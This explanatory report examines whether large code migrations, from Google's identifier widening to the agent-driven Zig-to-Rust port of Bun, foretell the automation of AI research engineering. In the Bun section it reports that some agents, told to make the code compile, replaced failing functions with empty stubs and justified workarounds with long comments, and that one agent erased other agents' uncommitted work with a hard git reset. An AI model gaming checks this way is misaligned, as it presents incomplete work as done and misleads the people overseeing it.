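# Using large-scale code migration tasks to forecast automation of AI research engineering

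## What is a code migration, and why might it predict the automation of AI research engineering?

A code migration, or port, moves existing software to another programming language, framework, library version or kind of hardware while keeping what the software does. Software companies have long put migrations off because one can occupy a team of engineers for years, and even a successful one leaves users with the same program. In 2026, migrations became much faster. Agents, which are language models that work in a loop, using tools such as a compiler and acting on the results, now port programs of hundreds of thousands of lines in days or weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that individual developers on its staff migrated ten code packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines in one month.

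*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) notes that the leading AI companies aim to automate AI research itself, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. A key part of that research is engineering: building, running and speeding up the software that companies use to train, test and serve their models. Most of this engineering happens out of public view, but companies often publish their ports. If skill at porting predicts skill at research engineering, forecasters outside the companies can use those ports as an early warning that research engineering is being automated.

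### Kinds of migration

People use the term "code migration" for jobs of very different sizes. Anthropic's guide uses it only for moving a production codebase to a new language, as in the company's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024), which describes practice at Google, defines a migration more broadly, as any change across a codebase required by a new language version, framework, programming interface or data type.

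A toy case shows why even a change of language is more than translation. Suppose a Python program numbers the days of the week from 0 to 6 and has a function that counts forwards or backwards from a given day:

```python
def shift_day(day, shift):
    return (day + shift) % 7
```

The obvious TypeScript version looks the same and compiles without complaint:

```typescript
function shiftDay(day: number, shift: number): number {
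  return (day + shift) % 7;
}
```

The Python and TypeScript versions give the same result for positive shifts, but three days before day 1 is day 5 in Python and day −2 in TypeScript, because the languages handle the remainder of a negative number differently. A faithful TypeScript port therefore has to use `((day + shift) % 7 + 7) % 7`. The Python function is the reference system, the old program whose behaviour defines what the ported program must do. A test suite, a set of automatic checks that a program must pass, would catch a port that missed this difference only if one of the checks used a negative shift.

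Other difficulties come from knowledge that nobody wrote down. Anthropic gives the example of a Python function that accepts any object with the right methods. TypeScript requires a declaration of what the function accepts and returns, and whoever writes it may have to read the whole codebase to find out which objects callers pass in.

A framework migration changes the structure around the code but can leave the language the same. Google Cloud describes an example from AI, moving production models from TensorFlow to JAX, two of Google's toolkits for building neural networks. Library migration is narrower. *MigrateLib* (2025), which presents a tool for the job, divides it into finding every use of the old library, finding the matching functions in the new one, and swapping them. Some migrations change only the library's version. *CODEMENV* (2025), a benchmark of such tasks, gives the example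 of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, where versions 1.26 and 2.0 need different code for the same result.

Even changing a data type can be a large job in a big codebase. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Google Ads, which had stored the identifiers of users, merchants and campaigns as 32-bit integers and was running out of numbers. The identifiers appeared in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files, often as plain integers that a simple search could not distinguish from other integers. Google expected the full change to 64 bits to take hundreds of engineer-years by hand.

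Hardware migrations stretch the definition furthest. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) analysed 38,156 recorded changes from Google's effort to make its server software run on Arm processors as well as x86 ones. Only about 1% adapted program code, while 84% dealt with build and configuration files. Christopher and colleagues also require much more than getting the software to compile. They count a migration as done only when the software reaches parity in performance, security and stability, so "keeping what the software does" can include keeping its speed.

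### What an AI research engineer does

Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Research engineers work on all four, but mostly on designing and running experiments. Anthropic, for example, advertised for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* who wants a roughly even split between research and engineering. The duties include designing experiments to make training more efficient, adding new model architectures to the training code, responding to alarms during launches, and tracing faults through every layer from hardware to learning dynamics.

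Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is the best inside account of such a project. It describes the training of SmolLM3, a small open language model. The team first chose a training framework, then ran more than a hundred small experiments, most changing one thing at a time, to settle the model's design and its mix of training text. These experiments and later debugging used 161,280 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, compared with 276,480 for the main run, which took about a month on 384 GPUs.

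Within hours of the launch, training speed dropped sharply. The engineers saw that the drops coincided with slow disk reads and found that the shared storage system was evicting parts of their 24-terabyte dataset. They copied the data onto each machine, but the drops continued. They then reproduced the problem on a single machine, which ruled out the hardware, and noticed that speed dropped more in runs planned to be longer. That led them to the dataloader, the component that feeds text to the model, which was building an index that grew with the length of the run. They replaced it with the dataloader from their previous model instead of repairing it.

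This was a small port, and it introduced a new fault: the training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, became noisier. The ported dataloader read each document straight through, so one long, bad file could fill a whole batch. The team shuffled the data in advance and relaunched.

The worst fault appeared only after two days of apparently healthy training. After about a trillion tokens (fragments of words), the new model was scoring below its smaller predecessor at the same stage, although its loss was still falling steadily. The engineers reviewed what they had never tested separately and suspected tensor parallelism, which splits a model's layers across several GPUs. They trained a smaller model with and without it, and the split version performed worse. The cause was that every GPU in a group started from the same random seed. The team fixed this with a couple of lines of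 code and restarted the run from the beginning.

Research engineers port code at particular points, when they bring a component over from an older framework, move a model to a new framework or chip, or rebuild a published architecture inside their own training code. The rest of the SmolLM3 work was mostly diagnosing problems and choosing experiments. Diagnosis and porting overlap in one respect, since the engineers found the seed fault by comparing a new system with an old one they trusted.

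### Measuring agents and naming the milestones

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold, assigns its tasks, runs its tools and, on large jobs, coordinates several agents. Results reported for a model nearly always come from running it in some scaffold, and a better scaffold can improve them.

The usual yardstick for what agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators time skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, run an agent on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

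p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, the horizon for 80% success is only a quarter of *h*.

METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon measures how much serial human labour an AI can replace, not how long it can work alone. The AI's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the code, much like a freelancer in the first week.

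AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the AI research and development that people do now. Because "some" covers everything from a coding assistant upwards, forecasters need more precise milestones. Ajeya Cotra offers three on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. At *adequacy*, AI systems could make some progress without people, even if with great difficulty. At *parity*, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed up progress, as it already would in chess. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, defines parity for a single company as the point at which an AI developer would lose less by dismissing its human researchers and engineers than by going back to 2020-era AI.

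Parity is weaker than full automation, because people may still be better at many important subtasks when AI reaches parity. Greenblatt sets full automation at the point where dismissing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a third milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. These differences in definition alone can make two forecasts differ by years.

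Forecasts of when AI will reach this level are called timelines. Takeoff is how fast AI improves once it does much of AI research. Successful ports could matter for both, since they may show how near automation is and may also make some research cheaper immediately. Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, partly because he had seen agents complete enormous software tasks.

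### From ports to research engineering

The argument that ports foretell automation has three steps.

1. Agents complete large ports.
2. Large ports need skills that AI research engineering also needs.
3. So success at ports comes before the automation of that engineering.

Evidence that agents complete large ports now comes from outside Anthropic too. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port that produced 800,000 lines of production Rust and that GitHub could not have afforded before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), it took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (batches of proposed changes), with people reviewing the work and new releases going out throughout. "Complete" can mean that the code compiles, that it passes its tests or that customers rely on it, and people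 may have done more or less of the work.

The claim that code migration and research engineering share skills is somewhat plausible on its face. Porting a large program requires understanding someone else's code, splitting the job into pieces, keeping conventions consistent across thousands of files and tracing failures to their causes. Research engineers do all of this. But Greenblatt offers a narrower explanation for agents' success at ports. In his view, ports tend to need few new ideas, and anyone can verify the results quickly, automatically and at low cost. An agent can write a test suite and work against it until the budget runs out, so it can usually recover from bad decisions. He finds agents especially good at building drop-in replacements for existing software. The argument for using migrations as a forecast holds only if the shared skills include those that limit the pace of research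 engineering.

The conclusion also makes a claim about order, which shared skills alone do not establish. Porting might be necessary for research engineering but far from sufficient, in which case success would remove one obstacle and be only weak evidence about how long the others will last. A successful port is evidence that automation is near only to the extent that agents would have been less likely to complete it if automation were still distant.

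### Four conditions for a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before an outcome does, and so helps to predict it. Economists, for example, use building permits to anticipate construction. Chan and colleagues treat evaluations of AI capabilities as leading indicators of research automation, but warn that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and that scores on them may translate poorly into real productivity. To be a useful indicator, and not just impressive, a result must meet four conditions.

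To be a useful predictor, performance on code migration has to improve before AI research engineering is automated, and early enough for someone to act on the news. The order in which models gain these abilities matters, and it can differ from the order in which the public learns of them. A company may use a model on its own research for months before anyone outside sees how well it can migrate code.

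An indicator also has to share causes with the outcome it predicts. Building permits predict construction because both result from a decision to build. Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on checkable tasks, but when METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. An indicator that rises because of training on checkable work may stop tracking an outcome that also depends on judgment.

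An indicator must also be able to distinguish small advances from large ones, which it can't do once every new model gets full marks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's task suite as it neared this point, when the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR itself came to call its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. A record of only whether an agent finished a port has two possible values, so it soon stops registering progress unless observers also track the port's size, cost or number of faults.

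Finally, the indicator must be hard to satisfy without the underlying ability. Epoch AI, a research group, recounts that models matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. GDPval had looked like an excellent predictor of job automation. A model could appear to succeed at a port without the underlying ability if, for example, the test suite is too thin to expose errors, the model's training data contains a finished version of the same program, or an engineer quietly makes the difficult decisions.

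## How were large migrations automated before agents could port whole programs?

Before agents could port whole programs, engineers made the difficult decisions in a migration and automated the repetitive edits. For years they used fixed rules. From 2023, some companies gave language models the edits that were too varied for rules, while engineers and conventional software still chose what to change and checked the results. Several companies then published the percentage of the work that AI had done, but each counted something different, so the percentages are a poor measure of AI progress.

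### Rewriting code by rule

The simplest rule is a text search-and-replace, which often also matches unrelated functions whose names contain the search text. Better tools work on a syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts. A function call, for example, is one node with its arguments beneath it.

Wasserman (2013), in *Scalable, Example-Based Refactorings with Refaster*, describes a Google tool that lets engineers write a rule as an example of Java code before and after the change. One rule replaced an old function for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text:

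```java
// before
Base64.encodeWebSafe(bytes, false)

// after
BaseEncoding.base64Url().omitPadding().encode(bytes)
```

Applying the rule takes four steps.

1. The compiler parses every file into a syntax tree. The old call becomes a node with two arguments, an expression that yields bytes and the fixed value `false`.
2. The tool searches the trees for nodes of the same shape. The word `bytes` is a placeholder, so any expression of the right type fits there, however long it is.
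3. The tool swaps in the new call and puts the original expression where the placeholder stood.
4. Engineers run the tests that depend on the changed files and send the changes for review.

Refaster could cover Google's whole Java codebase in 5 to 20 minutes.

Searching for code by its shape alone can match the wrong code. OpenRewrite is another rule-based tool, and its documentation, *Lossless Semantic Trees (LST)*, gives the example of `logger.info("Hi")`, which looks the same in either of two logging libraries. OpenRewrite therefore records the type of every expression in its tree, even when another file or project defines that type. It also keeps the original spacing so that it can turn the tree back into code without altering lines the rule didn't change.

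Google refactored C++ code with ClangMR, described in *Large-scale automated refactoring using ClangMR* (Wright, Jasper and colleagues, 2013). The tool collects the commands needed to compile the entire codebase, compiles the code on many machines that hold the syntax trees in memory, and applies the refactoring rules to all the trees in parallel. This is fast, but it limits each rule to information from one source file and the files it includes.

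Writing a rule takes time, so it is worthwhile only when the same edit recurs often. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* gives Google's rule of thumb that an engineer with more than about 500 edits to make should learn the tools instead of making the changes by hand. Google's software then splits the full set of edits into small batches, tests each one and finds a reviewer. Review also takes little effort, because one expert who knows the rule can approve most batches with pattern-matching tools and read only the unusual ones. Google could submit thousands of changes a day this way.

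### Where fixed rules break down

Refaster's Base64 rule misses this code, although it does exactly the same thing:

```java
boolean doPadding = false;
Base64.encodeWebSafe(bytes, doPadding);
```

The second argument is now a variable instead of the fixed value `false`, so the code no longer matches the rule's pattern. A tool would have to trace the variable's value through the program to recognize that the two versions are equivalent, and Wasserman left that out to keep Refaster simple. Engineers can write another rule for the variant or fix it by hand, which works well when there are few variants. A rule can also match code it should leave alone. If the new function calls the old one, the rule may rewrite that call so that the new function calls itself forever.

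Some migrations have too many variants for syntax-tree rules. For example, Google had thousands of test files written for JUnit3, an old version of a Java testing library. Nikolov and colleagues judged that such rules could not convert the files to JUnit4 because there were too many edge cases. A person could convert each file fairly easily.

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested rule-based migration without a developer's help. The study ran OpenRewrite's standard upgrade on 228 Java projects that worked on Java 8 but failed to build on Java 17. After the upgrade, 54.4% of the projects compiled, but only 7.0% passed their original tests. In 69 projects, OpenRewrite could not build its syntax tree. When a library had no compatible version, OpenRewrite made the edits its rules covered and left the rest to a developer. These results understate the value of rules, because the study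 excluded the easiest migrations and OpenRewrite's makers never meant it to work unaided. Still, the gap between the two percentages shows how much of a migration can remain after the code compiles.

Rule-based tools can still reduce model use. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed program to upgrade each project's libraries to their latest versions, then had an agent repair whatever broke. This did about as well as an agent that looked up the versions and made all the changes itself, and it used the model 11% less.

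Without good rules, engineers spent years migrating code manually. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's earlier attempt to widen a single identifier from 32 to 64 bits took about two years. Developers searched for the identifier's name with text patterns, read through the matches and edited the code by hand.

The paper illustrates the difficulty of widening identifiers from 32 to 64 bits with an imaginary toy shop. The first bit of each toy's identifier records whether the shop's supplier made it after 2024, and the program reads that bit by shifting the number 31 places. Once the identifier has 64 bits, the shift must be 63. The old line still compiles, and a text search for the identifier finds it but doesn't show that the 31 has to change.

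### Google's identifier migration

Google had dozens more identifiers to widen, and for these Ziftci and colleagues built a system that ran every night. Starting from one identifier, it used Kythe, an index of Google's codebase, to find every place that referred to it, then every place that referred to those places, up to five steps away. The resulting list was deliberately long and included many irrelevant entries. The search could still miss references more than five steps away, so the team relied on tests and cautious releases to catch them.

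Simple rules then sorted the list into places that definitely needed a change, places that plausibly did, and places that were clearly irrelevant. A test that used −5 as an identifier, for example, definitely needed a larger number, because −5 fits in 32 bits and would not test the change. The system sent the definite and plausible cases to the model, and developers investigated any the rules could not classify.

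The model was a version of Google's Gemini with extra training on the company's own code. For each file it received the full text, the lines that probably needed changing and a short instruction in English to widen the identifier and put larger values in the tests. It could also edit other lines in the file. The system made three attempts at each file and picked at random among the successful ones. An attempt had to pass six checks, which ran from cheapest to most expensive:

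1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. The edit changed more than spacing.
3. The new file parsed, and its syntax tree differed from the old one.
4. The model, when shown both versions, confirmed that the change was necessary.
5. The code compiled.
6. The regression tests passed.

If a file failed any of these, a developer migrated it by hand. Developers also inspected every successful edit, corrected it where necessary and sent it to the team that owned the code.

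In twelve months, three developers migrated 39 identifiers through 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits. An edit is one character added, removed or replaced, so turning `int` into `long` counts as three. The model generated 74.45% of the changes and 69.46% of the edits. Developers accepted 36% of all changes exactly as the model wrote them, altered another 38% that the model had generated, and wrote the remaining 26% themselves.

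Some of the manual work came from model errors, such as reformatting a file or adding a pointless comment instead of making the change. Some came from files that were too long for the model to read or were written in Dart, which was rare in its training data. The two largest migrations also needed a slow release across several teams, which the system did not help with.

The three developers estimated that the system halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations. This is weak evidence for the exact size of the saving, because nobody timed the work and the developers had helped to shape the system. Halving the time is still plausible, because the system wrote about two thirds of the edits and spared developers much of the searching.

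Google uses the same threshold for its other migrations. Nikolov and colleagues count a migration as a success if AI saves at least 50% of the total time, including the time spent finding the code, reviewing the changes and releasing them. If rewriting code takes 40% of that time, a tool that did all of it instantly would still fail. By the developers' estimate, the identifier migration only just passed.

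Even with a model making the edits, Google's JUnit migration could go only as fast as engineers could review them. Google converted 5,359 test files in three months, and about 87% of the generated code was merged unchanged. It deliberately limited the number of changes it generated each week to avoid overwhelming the reviewers.

### Airbnb's retry loop

In 2024, Airbnb converted nearly 3,500 test files from Enzyme, an ageing toolkit for testing parts of a web page, to React Testing Library. The two toolkits test pages too differently for Airbnb to just swap one for the other, and deleting the old tests would have left large parts of the site untested. Covey-Brandt describes the conversion in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*.

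The model first rewrote each file for the new toolkit, then fixed any failing tests, and finally fixed style and type errors. Each stage had an automatic check. When a file failed, the software sent the model the errors and the latest version of the file, repeating this until the file passed or reached a limit. Most of the low- and medium-complexity files that succeeded did so within ten attempts. Covey-Brandt found this brute-force repetition more effective than refining the instructions.

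Harder files needed more context in the prompt. By the end, a prompt could contain up to 50 related files, including the code under test and good tests from the same project. Choosing the right files helped more than wording the request well.

The first full run converted 75% of the files in four hours. Engineers then picked five to ten failures with a common cause, adjusted the prompts or scripts until those files passed, and ran all the remaining files again. Repeating this for four days raised the total to 97%. By then the software had tried to convert some of the remaining files 50 to 100 times, so the engineers finished the last hundred or so by hand in about a week, starting from the model's failed drafts.

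The whole project took six weeks, compared with an original estimate of a year and a half of engineering time. Nobody tested that estimate, but even if it was several times too high, the project saved a lot of time. The runs and the manual finish took less than two of the six weeks, so most of the time probably went into building the software around the model. Engineers also achieved the rise from 75% to 97% by diagnosing failures, without a better model, so a forecaster who saw only the final figure would credit the model with some of their work.

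### Bloomberg's unanswered pull requests

Bloomberg tried a similar approach on thousands of separate repositories, each with a team that could accept or ignore the result. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns. One aimed to change the packaging of about 1,900 Python repositories, and the other to move about 6,700 C++ repositories to CMake, a standard build system. Neither was urgent, and without automation most of the work would have stayed on the teams' to-do lists.

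Corchero and colleagues gave the model one limited task in each repository and used ordinary software for nearly everything else, because they wanted any step that had to be repeatable or auditable to give the same result every time. When they had earlier asked a model to categorize packages, it sometimes put the same package in different categories on different runs. They were also wary of large jobs, citing a benchmark on which the success rate fell from 91.3% for repositories under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000. Agents have since ported much larger programs, but the concern about consistency remains, because one mistake in checking could affect hundreds of repositories.

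In the C++ campaign, the model read the old configuration and listed its contents in a fixed format. Templates, rather than the model, then generated the new build file. The software compiled each project and ran its tests before opening a pull request. Bloomberg converted one highly standardised group of projects using fixed rules alone.

The Python repositories varied too much for templates, so the model edited the files itself. It also needed facts that were not in the source code, such as which libraries each program loaded when it ran. Bloomberg took these from production records. HubSpot had a similar problem when it planned its own move away from Enzyme. HubSpot often used other code to generate its tests, so reading the source would have undercounted them. It recorded Enzyme's use in running programs instead.

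As Bloomberg moved to stronger models, the engineers let them generate more of the changes but never let them take over the checks.

The two campaigns produced 2,333 pull requests by the end of April 2026. Two months later, teams had merged 729 of them. They had merged 34.2% of the C++ requests and rejected 8.1%, while for Python they had merged 10.5% and rejected 21.8%. Most of the rest had received no decision.

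Some of the failures were technical. The Python pipeline often failed to open a request because it could not work out a project's dependencies. More seriously, a library's import name can differ from the name of the package that supplies it, and a wrong guess about the package would pass every check and fail only when the program ran. The pipeline also did not run each project's own tests, and one developer complained that a change had broken some of them.

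Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the campaigns to these checks. A C++ team received a change that already compiled and passed its tests, while a Python team had to deploy the change to find out whether it worked. Their explanation is plausible, but the C++ campaign also started earlier, covered more uniform projects, and had a part-time engineer to help with reviews. Two campaigns are too few to separate these causes.

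A low merge rate can also understate how useful the generated changes were. In 34 of the 51 Python repositories where the team rejected a request, the team later completed the migration itself, and 14 of those teams reused most of the generated changes. Bloomberg estimates that the merged requests alone saved well over a thousand person-days.

### What "percent automated" measures

The companies' headline figures differ in what they count and in who or what decides that a piece of work has succeeded.

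| Programme | Figure | Share of what? | What counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, identifiers | 74.45% | 595 code changes | The model wrote the first version, even if a developer then altered it |
| Google, identifiers | 69.46% | 93,574 character edits | The model made the edit |
| Google, JUnit | about 87% | Code the model generated | Engineers committed it unchanged |
| Airbnb | 97% | Nearly 3,500 test files | The file passed the automatic checks, after any number of attempts |
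| Bloomberg, C++ | 34.2% | 2,039 pull requests | The owning team merged it |
| Bloomberg, Python | 10.5% | 294 pull requests | The owning team merged it |

Within one programme, the choice of measure can change the result. Google's 74% would have been 36% if it had counted only changes that no developer touched. Bloomberg's rates would have been about 10% for C++ and under 2% for Python if it had divided its merged requests by all the repositories it hoped to migrate. Airbnb's figure would have been 75% if the engineers had stopped after the first run.

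Success rates depend just as much on how a finished migration is defined. On Liu and colleagues' 300 Java projects, an agent succeeded 71.67% of the time when a project only had to build and pass its tests on the new version of Java. Its success rate fell to about 15% when every library also had to be up to date, a requirement its instructions had not mentioned.

None of the figures in the table measures the share of human labour that AI replaced, because they all leave out the work engineers had already done to split each job into small pieces, decide what information the model would see and write the checks. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could have organised the migration itself, which is much closer to what a research engineer does.

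These figures also can't be used to show a trend. Bloomberg used much newer models than Google or Airbnb but reported the lowest percentages, so plotting the figures by date would make AI appear to have become worse at migrating code.

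## How do agents port a whole codebase, and what does it cost?

In the migrations at Google, Airbnb and Bloomberg, engineers planned the work and gave a model one small piece at a time. In the Bun port of May 2026, agents helped write the translation rules, translated every file, reviewed one another's code and fixed errors until the tests passed. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the agents and describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

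Most of the evidence on large agent ports comes from developers describing their own successes. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic sells. Mike Krieger, who ported a Python program, also works at Anthropic, and GitHub ported the software for a coding assistant that it sells. Developers have little reason to publish ports that failed, so these cases are good evidence of what agents can do but can't be used to estimate reliably how often they succeed.

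### Preparing the Bun port

Besides running JavaScript programs, Bun installs their packages, bundles their files and runs their tests. Before the port it consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Zig expects programmers to free memory themselves:

```zig
const buf = try allocator.alloc(u8, 1024);
defer allocator.free(buf); // forget this line and the memory leaks
```

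Rust frees memory automatically when the variable that owns it goes out of use, and its compiler rejects most code that would use the memory afterwards:

```rust
let buf = vec![0u8; 1024]; // Rust frees this when buf goes out of use
```

Bun's team kept finding leaks and crashes, mostly in code that combined manually managed memory with memory managed by the JavaScript engine. Sumner expected Rust to prevent many of them.

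Before the agents wrote any code, he decided to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages. He also decided that the Rust would closely copy the structure of the Zig, even where a Rust programmer would have written it differently, so that his team could still maintain it. He had the unusual advantage that Bun's test suite was in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions.

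The preparation had three steps.

1. **Rulebook.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. The newsletter writer Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, puts its length at 600 lines and quotes some of the rules. One banned Rust's standard file and network functions, because Bun makes its own calls to the operating system.
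2. **Memory lifetimes.** The Zig code often left it unstated how long a piece of memory had to last and which part of the program should free it, but Rust needs to know. Agents went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed an answer. Two more agents checked each proposal, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult.
3. **Three-file trial.** An agent translated three files by the rulebook while, according to Anthropic, another translated them "like a senior Rust engineer". A third compared the two versions and wrote new rules from the differences. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files.

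Anthropic advises throwing away the files from such a trial, since the purpose is to improve the rules.

### Sixty-four agents in one codebase

The full translation went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the code and were overwriting one another's files. They were using Git, a program that tracks changes to code. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted work, and another ran `git stash pop`, which brings it back. An agent then ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which deletes it.

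Giving every agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk. Sumner instead had the instructions changed so that agents could use Git only to commit specific files and could not run the Rust compiler or any other slow command. He later split the work among four copies, with 16 agents in each.

At its fastest, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner's log shows commits adding about 758,000 lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May. None of the code worked yet. Gergely estimates that translation took about two of the 11 days, and most of the rest went to making the code compile and pass its tests.

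Every change went through a loop in which one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. Sumner calls the review adversarial because the reviewers have to look for reasons the code is wrong. They work in separate contexts, so they see the change but none of the reasoning behind it. Sumner separates them from the author because he thinks authors tend to want their work accepted, and that this is as true of Claude as of people.

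One mistake that the reviewers caught involved a pipe, a channel between two programs. In simplified form, the code was:

```rust
// Compiles, but Rust frees the pipe too early
pipe.close(on_pipe_close);

// Corrected
Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close);
```

The call to `close` only schedules the closing. A library written in C keeps using the pipe's memory for a moment, then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees it. In the first version, Rust had already freed the memory by then, so the library would use freed memory and `on_pipe_close` would free it a second time. The corrected version keeps Rust from freeing the memory. The Rust compiler accepted both versions because it can't check what a C library does.

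When reviewers found the same mistake in many files, the fix was to add a rule and have agents redo the affected files. According to Anthropic, the main lesson of its ports is that engineers should fix the process that produces the code and leave individual errors to the agents.

### From 16,000 compiler errors to a passing test suite

Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately, to make it compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates, but Bun's Zig code was full of them. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, which is based on the port's public commit history, describes a 175-line script that an agent wrote to sort 96 crates into tiers, from those that depended on nothing up to the largest subsystems.

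After agents removed the circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script ran the compiler once, saved the errors to a file and grouped them, and 64 agents divided them up. This took about 12 hours, much of it overnight.

Told to get all the crates to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, or stubs, instead of fixing them. Others left workarounds and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify them. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped doing both within hours.

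The next target was to make the program start and report its version number. At first it crashed immediately. Agents then worked through Bun's commands one by one, followed by the tests in batches of about 100 files. Some tests used up every network connection on the machine or started about 10,000 processes, so Sumner limited the tests' memory and processing power. The machine still crashed several times.

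Finally, the full test suite ran on six combinations of operating system and processor. On Linux alone it had more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. After the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, when every test passed on all six combinations. He reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

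By then he had run about 50 of these automated workflows. His own part in the port was considerable:

- He chose Rust, the all-at-once approach and the close copying of the old structure.
- He worked out the translation rules with Claude and read through the rulebook and the lifetime table.
- He decided what each workflow should do and in what order.
- For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong, as with the Git commands and the stubs.
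- He compared much of the Rust with the original Zig, and checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies.
- He confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and decided to merge.

Sumner wrote almost none of the Rust, but his part in the port required thorough knowledge of Bun. Most of his interventions corrected how the agents worked, and each took him little time because one new instruction applied to all 64 agents. The port is therefore much stronger evidence about agents' ability to carry out a plan than about their ability to make one.

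### What the Bun port cost

AI companies charge by the token, and charge less for input that the model has recently processed and kept in a cache. Up to the merge, the port used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion cached ones. At Anthropic's list prices this came to about $165,000, or

$165,000 ÷ 535,496 lines ≈ $0.31 per line of Zig.

The agents produced nearly 1,300 output tokens for every line of Zig. A line of code contains far fewer tokens than that, so most of the output went to reasoning, reviews and repairs.

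Anthropic says that migrating a million lines used to cost $3 to $4 million in engineers' time, spread over four years. At $165,000, the Bun port was 18 to 24 times cheaper, not counting engineers' time and later repairs. But Anthropic does not explain where its figure comes from, and Bun had a million lines only after it was ported to Rust. If the cost of manual migration depends on the size of the old program, migrating Bun by hand would have cost $1.6 to $2.1 million, and the port was 10 to 13 times cheaper.

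Sumner's own estimate implies a smaller saving. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Gergely compares the $165,000 token cost to one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company, so three engineers would cost $495,000, or three times as much. The true ratio is probably higher, because employers pay more than base salary and specialists of this kind are expensive. Still, a forecaster should treat "18 to 24 times" as the top of a wide range. The time saving is easier to believe, because 11 days is much faster even if Sumner's estimate is several times too high.

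Sumner's 11 days of work would cost about $5,000 at the same salary, which barely changes the result. Work after the merge matters more. Users and developers found 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one, and the team fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, like the remainder in the weekday example. The team also went through 11 rounds of automated security review and set up fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes.

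The first stable release, Bun 1.4, came out in August, three months after the merge. Shortly before the release, the developer Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted 15,800 commits by Bun's bot in one month, compared with about 6,500 in the whole port. Many of these were probably new features or fixes for old bugs, so not all of them should count toward the cost of the port. The $165,000 paid for a program that passed its tests, but nobody has published the cost of getting from there to a stable release.

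### Other ways to run a port

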